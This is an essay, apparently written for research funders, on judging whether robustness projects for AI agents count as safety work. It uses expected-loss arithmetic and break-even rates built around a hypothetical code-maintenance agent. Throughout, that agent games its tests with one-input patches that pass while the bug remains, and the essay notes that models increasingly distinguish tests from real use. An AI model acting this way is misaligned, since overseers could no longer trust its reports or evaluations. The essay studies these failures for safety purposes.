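Rabanser and colleagues give an agent that always fails a consistency score of 1, the same as one that always succeeds, because they want to measure consistency separately from accuracy. Hägele and colleagues likewise count a model that makes the same mistake every time as perfectly coherent. An agent that solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four has an accuracy of 60% and a consistency of 1, and a company can assign it only the six. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on each of the ten has the same accuracy but a consistency of 0.04, and nobody knows in advance when to trust it.

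The company can only do this if it can see which tasks fail. Suppose the maintenance agent fixes a bug on three attempts out of five and writes a one-input patch on the other two, and training then makes it write the one-input patch every time. If the team scores attempts by whether the bug is gone, consistency rises from 0.04 to 1 while accuracy falls from 60% to zero. If the team scores them by whether the tests pass, accuracy is 100% and consistency is 1 both before and after training, so the team can't detect the change from these scores. The researchers saw a harmless version of the first effect on GAIA, where some models were more consistent on harder questions, probably because they reliably got them wrong.

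### Knowing when it will fail

Predictability is different because improving it does not make an agent better at pursuing a wrong goal. If an agent's confidence becomes a better guide to its results, the agent acts as before, but people can better judge when to check its work.

In 100 attempts, the old maintenance agent with a 10% goal-failure rate produced 54 real repairs and 6 misleading patches. Suppose it now reports low confidence in three of the misleading patches and four of the real repairs. An engineer takes over those seven, and each takeover adds the same small loss as rejecting a broken patch. The expected loss per attempt falls from 2.32 to 0.97, even though the agent is no better at its job.

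That result requires the agent's confidence to track whether the bug is gone. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after it had finished, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and to consider whether it had met errors or left steps undone. An agent that treats passing the tests as its job could honestly report that everything went well, even if the bug remained. Calibration alone would not help either, because a perfectly calibrated agent can report the same confidence in every patch, leaving users unable to tell which ones to check. Telling them apart requires discrimination, which measures how often the agent is more confident in its successes than in its failures.

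Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence picks out the tasks it did correctly. On GAIA it has not improved noticeably, and some of the newest models do worse than older ones. On τ-bench it has generally improved, but most models still did no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed modest ability. Improving discrimination is therefore a promising kind of reliability work for someone worried about misdirection, though current agents are not good enough at it for a company to depend on.

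### Disagreements about a word and disagreements about facts

Reliability engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a given period under given conditions. By this definition, a one-input patch is a failure because the intended function was to fix the bug. Rabanser and colleagues think the definition does not yet transfer to AI agents, partly because it is unclear what counts as a failure when an agent's result looks acceptable but violates an unstated requirement. They offer their metrics as interim measures.

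The traditional definition of reliability counts only success at the intended task, but greater reliability in this sense doesn't always help. At a goal-failure rate of 10%, the maintenance team's training raises the share of attempts that fix the bug from 54% to 81%, but it also raises the expected loss because misleading patches become more common.

An engineer using the traditional definition would cite the extra repairs as evidence that the agent has become much more reliable. Someone who shares Mikulik's worry could accept that and still oppose the project because of the extra misleading patches. So far, they disagree only about whether to call the project a success for reliability.

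They might also agree on a rule. Aviation and nuclear power do not treat all failures alike. The American aviation regulator sets a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours and tolerates lesser failures more often. Rabanser and colleagues' hard constraint on safety works the same way. It would block the training if misleading patches counted as violations. Their customer service rules cover unauthorized changes, wrong payments, skipped identity checks and manipulation by customers. A list for the maintenance agent would have to include reporting a bug as fixed when it is not.

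Some disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same words. One is how harmful misdirection is compared with a breakdown, which depends on the use. A chatbot that misstates a refund policy does limited damage either way, but an agent that maintains a power grid can do serious damage. The bigger factual dispute is over how the goal-failure rate changes as systems improve. If Barak is right about the trend, each new model should turn a smaller share of its predecessor's breakdowns into misdirection. If Redwood Research is right, that share should stay high wherever success is hard to check, as it is in the old code with few tests.

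## Deciding whether a robustness project counts as safety work

Reviewers have to judge applications before researchers agree on whether goal failures become rarer as systems improve. They can usually reach a decision by answering five questions in order.

1. Which component does the project make robust? Better perception, knowledge or persistence makes a system more competent, whereas a better reward model changes what it aims at. The table of techniques given earlier covers the common cases.
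2. Does anyone know the goal-failure rate, and is it above break-even? The rate that counts is the share of newly rescued attempts that end in misdirection. If it is below break-even, which was 5.8% for the maintenance agent, added competence lowers expected loss and the reviewer can go straight to question 4.
3. Does the project also lower the goal-failure rate, and by enough? If training raises the maintenance agent's share of competent attempts from 60% to 90%, the rate has to fall from 10% to 8.6% just to keep expected loss where it was.
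4. Is the gain more than general capability? If a larger model would have produced the same gain, the project has not added anything specific to safety.
5. Would it happen anyway? Safety money adds little to work that customers already pay for.

A project that fails question 3 makes things worse, so it is not safety work, however much it improves robustness. One that fails only question 4 or 5 may be well worth doing as ordinary engineering, and the company that benefits can pay for it.

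### What research agendas mean by robustness

An applicant can usually cite a published agenda that lists robustness as a priority, but that does not answer question 1. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines robust systems as those that continue to behave as intended in a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make them fail. A maintenance agent that submits broken code and one that writes one-input patches both fail to behave as intended, so this definition does not distinguish between them. The agenda's robustness section covers attacks through a model's inputs, tampering with its weights, and copying a model by training another on its outputs. Research on what goals systems have appears under interpretability.

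Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, kept the same definition of robustness. Their working definition of alignment, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", is almost identical to it. They explain that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so alignment research in practice deals only with behaviour. That is a fair description of the field, but it means a reviewer cannot tell capability failures from goal failures by the heading a project falls under.

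The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating reliability problems from goal failures. Its chapter on malfunctions has one section on reliability and another on loss of control, which discusses goal failures with CoinRun as the example. The report also notes that more capable systems could pursue misaligned goals more effectively, which is the worry Mikulik raised.

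### A test for side effects on capability

For question 4, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed a test in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that a single research team can run. They were concerned that a researcher can raise a safety score just by making a model smarter. A smarter model avoids some failures, but it can also do more damage or serve a malicious user better. Their example is an agent with a better model of the world, which may cause fewer unintended consequences but is also more capable in general. They call the general capability gains that come with safety work *capabilities externalities*.

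Because general capability has mixed effects on safety, Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to improve safety by more than it would have improved by default. This applies *differential progress*, the idea that people should speed up protective work relative to work that creates risk. They cite a 2002 paper on existential risks by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the idea.

In their test, a team first measures how much its method improves the safety metric, then how much it improves scores that track general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike a model's training data. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones also tend to be better at this. A method that only raises accuracy therefore moves a classifier along the existing trend, while a method that improves detection at the same accuracy moves it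 above the trend. Ren and colleagues studied how a benchmark ranks many models, whereas this test measures what one method does to one model.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire for researchers, and six of its fifteen questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities. One is whether the work advances general goals such as planning, sequential decision making or executing clear instructions, which would be a warning sign. Another is whether general cognitive ability in people strongly predicts the skill being studied. Training an agent to recover from tool errors would match at least planning and sequential decision making, though they say that no single answer is decisive.

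The test's result depends on the safety metric the team chooses. Suppose the recovery training helped the maintenance agent complete more tasks despite tool faults and left its general capability unchanged. The project would pass if the metric were completed tasks, but at a goal-failure rate of 10% it would still raise expected loss, because some of the completed tasks are one-input patches. Hendrycks and Mazeika list "aggressively executing wrong routines" among the hazards that research might address, but their two measurements detect it only if the team uses the goal-failure rate or the expected loss as its metric. Questions 2 and 3 therefore come first.

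They also reply to the objection that researchers must advance capabilities to study some safety problems. They argue that safety researchers have plenty of other neglected problems to work on and can wait for the rest of the field to supply the capabilities. This is convincing for general ability, but less so for an agent's skill with one company's old code. Nobody else is likely to supply that skill, and the agent needs it before testers can see what goals it pursues when working on that code.

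### Whether scale will remove capability failures

The commenter under Mikulik's note who defended the distinction between the two kinds of failure also argued that it has practical value. Capability failures might go away as systems are scaled up, while goal failures might get worse, so knowing which kind a project addresses would help in judging how important and neglected it is. If this is right, question 5 counts against most work on capability robustness.

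The claim that capability failures will be fixed without extra funding is mostly right. Larger models make fewer errors, and customers press developers to fix the rest. In the 2026 Singapore agenda, Bengio and colleagues describe reliability and security concerns as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents, and progress on them as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". But Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy, and resistance to deliberate attacks does not reliably improve with capability. Some reliability work would therefore not happen soon without extra money.

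The claim about goal failures is weaker. Bengio and colleagues write in the International AI Safety Report that early evidence suggests more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in the feedback they learn from. The newer experiments described earlier gave mixed results and mostly concern flawed rewards rather than goal failures under a correct reward.

Even so, scale alone could increase the number of goal failures even if their rate stays constant, because a system that breaks down less has more chances to pursue the wrong goal. The commenter's conclusion also doesn't require the assumption that goal failures get worse. Goal work is the better use of safety money if goal failures do not disappear by themselves. The evidence on released models supports that condition, since models seem to have improved mainly where developers worked on the problem.

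A project deserves less credit, and less blame, for a change that would mostly happen anyway, and a reviewer can estimate how much less. Suppose the next version of the underlying language model would raise the agent's share of competent attempts from 60% to 80% without any special training. The recovery project then accounts only for the rise from 80% to 90%. At a goal-failure rate of 2%, it would reduce loss by 0.20 per attempt instead of 0.59. At 10%, it would increase loss by 0.22 instead of 0.66.

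### When nobody knows the goal-failure rate

Most applicants will not have measured their system's goal-failure rate. The reviewer can still estimate the break-even rate, which depends only on how bad a breakdown or misdirection would be and how valuable a success would be. The break-even rate determines how many independent competent attempts testers would need to see, with no goal failures, to be 95% confident that the system's rate is below it.

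| Cost of misdirection | Break-even rate | Competent attempts needed with no goal failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 11 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 51 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 500 |

One misleading patch in the series would raise the middle figure from 51 to 81. The attempts must also resemble real use, especially the tasks where the old agent broke down. Testing only bugs with weak tests, where the proxy and the goal diverge, is reasonable but would overstate the overall rate. If the agent wrote misleading patches for 30% of those bugs, and they made up 20% of its work, the overall rate from this source would be 6%.

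Measuring an agent's failure rate before training it can greatly increase the expected saving. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the maintenance agent's rate of misleading patches is 2% and a 20% chance that it is 20%. The average is 5.6%, just under break-even, so the expected saving from recovery training is only 0.03 per attempt. If the team measured the rate first and went ahead only if it was 2%, the expected saving would be 0.47. Thirty competent attempts would be enough for this test. If the team took three or more misleading patches as a sign of the higher rate, it would be wrong less than 5% of the time in either case. The reviewer should therefore offer to fund the measurement before the training.

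Some rates are too low to measure this way. For the agent that maintained an electricity grid, the break-even rate was close to zero, and no feasible number of clean tests would show that the true rate was lower. Tests can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues write in the Singapore agenda that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Their International AI Safety Report says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Where misdirection could be catastrophic and nobody can measure its rate, a reviewer should assume that the rate is above break-even. The reviewer should then decline to fund work that only adds competence, and support work that lowers the rate or keeps the agent on tasks where someone can check the result.

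### Which work should come first

Suppose the maintenance team has two projects. The recovery training would raise the share of competent attempts from 60% to 90%, and work on the agent's goal would cut its goal-failure rate from 10% to 3%. Together they would lower expected loss from 2.32 per attempt to −0.30, which would make the agent worth using. The order doesn't affect the final loss, but it does affect the loss between the two projects. If the team does the goal work first, expected loss falls to 0.14 before the recovery training begins. If it does the recovery training first, expected loss rises to 2.98 and stays there until the team finishes the goal work, which it may never do.

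This argument concerns what the company releases. If it keeps the agent in a sandbox until both projects are done, the recovery training can come first without harming customers, and may reveal goal failures sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a different reason to start safety work early. They cite a report on aircraft acquisition for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development, and features added later cost more. Retraining a software agent is probably much cheaper than redesigning an aircraft, so the estimate applies only loosely to agents.

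A reviewer could fund both projects on the condition that the team measures both kinds of robustness on the same tasks before and after each stage. No general measures of either kind exist yet, but for a particular agent the team can count the attempts in which the agent stays competent, count how many of those miss the goal, and track what happens on tasks where the agent used to break down. The company would release the agent only once the expected loss calculated from those counts was below zero.

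### Recovery from tool errors

The maintenance team's proposal is not safety work in its present form. It makes the agent more persistent without lowering the goal-failure rate, and at a rate of 10% it raises expected loss from 2.32 to 2.98 per attempt.

Expected loss would fall, reversing the first part of that verdict, if fewer than 5.8% of the rescued attempts ended in misleading patches. It would also fall if the loss from a broken patch were more than 3.2 instead of 1, or if the loss from a misleading patch were less than 28 instead of 50, because either change would raise the break-even rate above 10%. The loss estimates therefore matter as much as the agent's behaviour, and the reviewer should ask the team to justify them.

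Even then, the project would do poorly on the last two questions, because it improves planning, which is a general ability, and because customers notice patches that do not run. If the rate turned out to be 2%, the company would itself have a good reason to pay for the training. Safety funding would make more sense for a system that cannot safely stop and whose breakdowns injure people, provided its goal-failure rate is below break-even.

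### Adversarial training of a reward model

Adversarial training of the reward model is safety work because it changes what the agent learns to aim at. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that if developers make a learned scorer hard enough to exploit, doing the task properly may become the easier way for a system to score well.

If the training doesn't change the agent's competence, any cut in its goal-failure rate helps. But the agent may also become more competent, because a better reward model trains it better. If its share of competent attempts rose to 90%, the project would do harm unless the goal-failure rate fell below 8.6%. The project could also fail to help at all if engineers had judged every repair correctly and the agent had learned to write one-input patches because the proxy and the goal always coincided in its training tasks. The team would then need to include tasks where they diverge.

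The gain from a more robust reward model can disappear if developers respond by optimizing harder. In the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, β measures how much a reward model's errors reduce quality as optimization moves further from the initial policy. Halving β doubles both the distance at which quality peaks and the quality gain at that peak. If the team then optimized to four times the old peak distance, the quality gain would be back to zero. The reviewer should therefore ask when the team will stop optimizing.

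Question 5 is the hardest for this project. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika rated adversarial robustness as highly important but among the least neglected of the research problems they assessed. Bengio and colleagues report in the International AI Safety Report that developers use adversarial training on almost all state-of-the-art models. Much of that effort is meant to stop users from getting past a model's safeguards, which is a different aim from this project's. The applicant should show that the reward model fails on kinds of exploit its developer does not already train against, and that a larger reward model would fail on them too.

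### Training a model to stop and ask

A project that trains an agent to stop and ask when unsure can be safety work, depending on what makes the agent stop. If the agent stops only when its commands keep failing, the training turns breakdowns into requests for help. For the maintenance agent, either one takes a few minutes, so expected loss stays at 2.32. If each breakdown had a loss of 20, the same project would be very useful.

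If the agent also stops when it doubts that a patch does what the engineers want, it can prevent misdirection. Sending a misleading patch to an engineer instead of to customers reduces the loss from 50 to 1, an improvement of 49. Interrupting a real repair causes a loss of 1 and forgoes a gain of 2, which is worse by 3. The project therefore lowers expected loss as long as at least 5.8% of the attempts the agent stops are misleading, or about one misleading patch for every 16 real repairs. This is the same break-even rate as before, because stopping an attempt is the reverse of rescuing one.

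At a goal-failure rate of 10%, even an agent that stopped at random would pass this test, because it would do less harm by doing less work. The reviewer should compare the share of misleading patches among the stopped attempts with the share among all competent attempts. If both are 10%, the agent has learned to stop more often but not to stop when its patch would be misleading.

The saving also depends on the engineers' answers. Bengio and colleagues note in the International AI Safety Report that people who supervise AI systems often trust them more than they should. If engineers approved half of the misleading patches that the agent referred to them, the saving per patch would fall from 49 to 24, and referrals would be worthwhile only if the agent interrupted no more than 8 real repairs for each misleading patch it referred. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare uncertainty estimates to the dials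 in a chemical plant, which operators learn to ignore if the readings are unreliable.

Companies have less reason to pay for this project than for recovery training, because customers dislike being interrupted by requests for help. Safety funding is therefore more useful here, but companies are also less likely to adopt the method. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat a strong trade-off with economic value as evidence that a method will not survive competition without regulation, so the applicant should report how many of these requests engineers will tolerate.

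### More varied training data

More varied training data can improve both capability robustness and goal robustness, so whether a project counts as safety work depends on what varies. The 2025 Singapore agenda recommends training on novel inputs so that systems meet their specification in a wide range of circumstances, and Bengio and colleagues' International AI Safety Report lists more diverse training environments as a promising way to address misalignment. As in CoinRun, only variation that separates the proxy from the goal can teach the agent which one to pursue. If the maintenance team adds unfamiliar languages and faulty tools but keeps the tests reliable, its project has the same effect as recovery training and should be classified the same way.

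The project is safety work if the team also adds bugs that the tests miss and the goal-failure rate falls far enough. If the share of competent attempts rises to 90%, a goal-failure rate above 8.6% would cause more harm than before. Between 3.6% and 8.6%, the company would lose less than it did, but would still do better not to use the agent. Below 3.6%, the agent would be worth using.

Whether the rate falls that far depends on how many kinds of divergence the new data covers. Suppose the data teaches the agent not to write one-input patches but has no effect on its other misleading patches. If one-input patches were half of the total, the rate would drop from 10% to 5% and expected loss would fall to 0.64. If they were a tenth, the rate would drop to 9% and expected loss would rise to 2.51, so the project would do harm despite removing the failure it targeted. The team should test the agent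 on a kind of divergence that its training data leaves out, such as bugs where the test itself is wrong. If the agent repairs those correctly too, it has probably learned to fix the bug rather than to distrust tests that check a single input.
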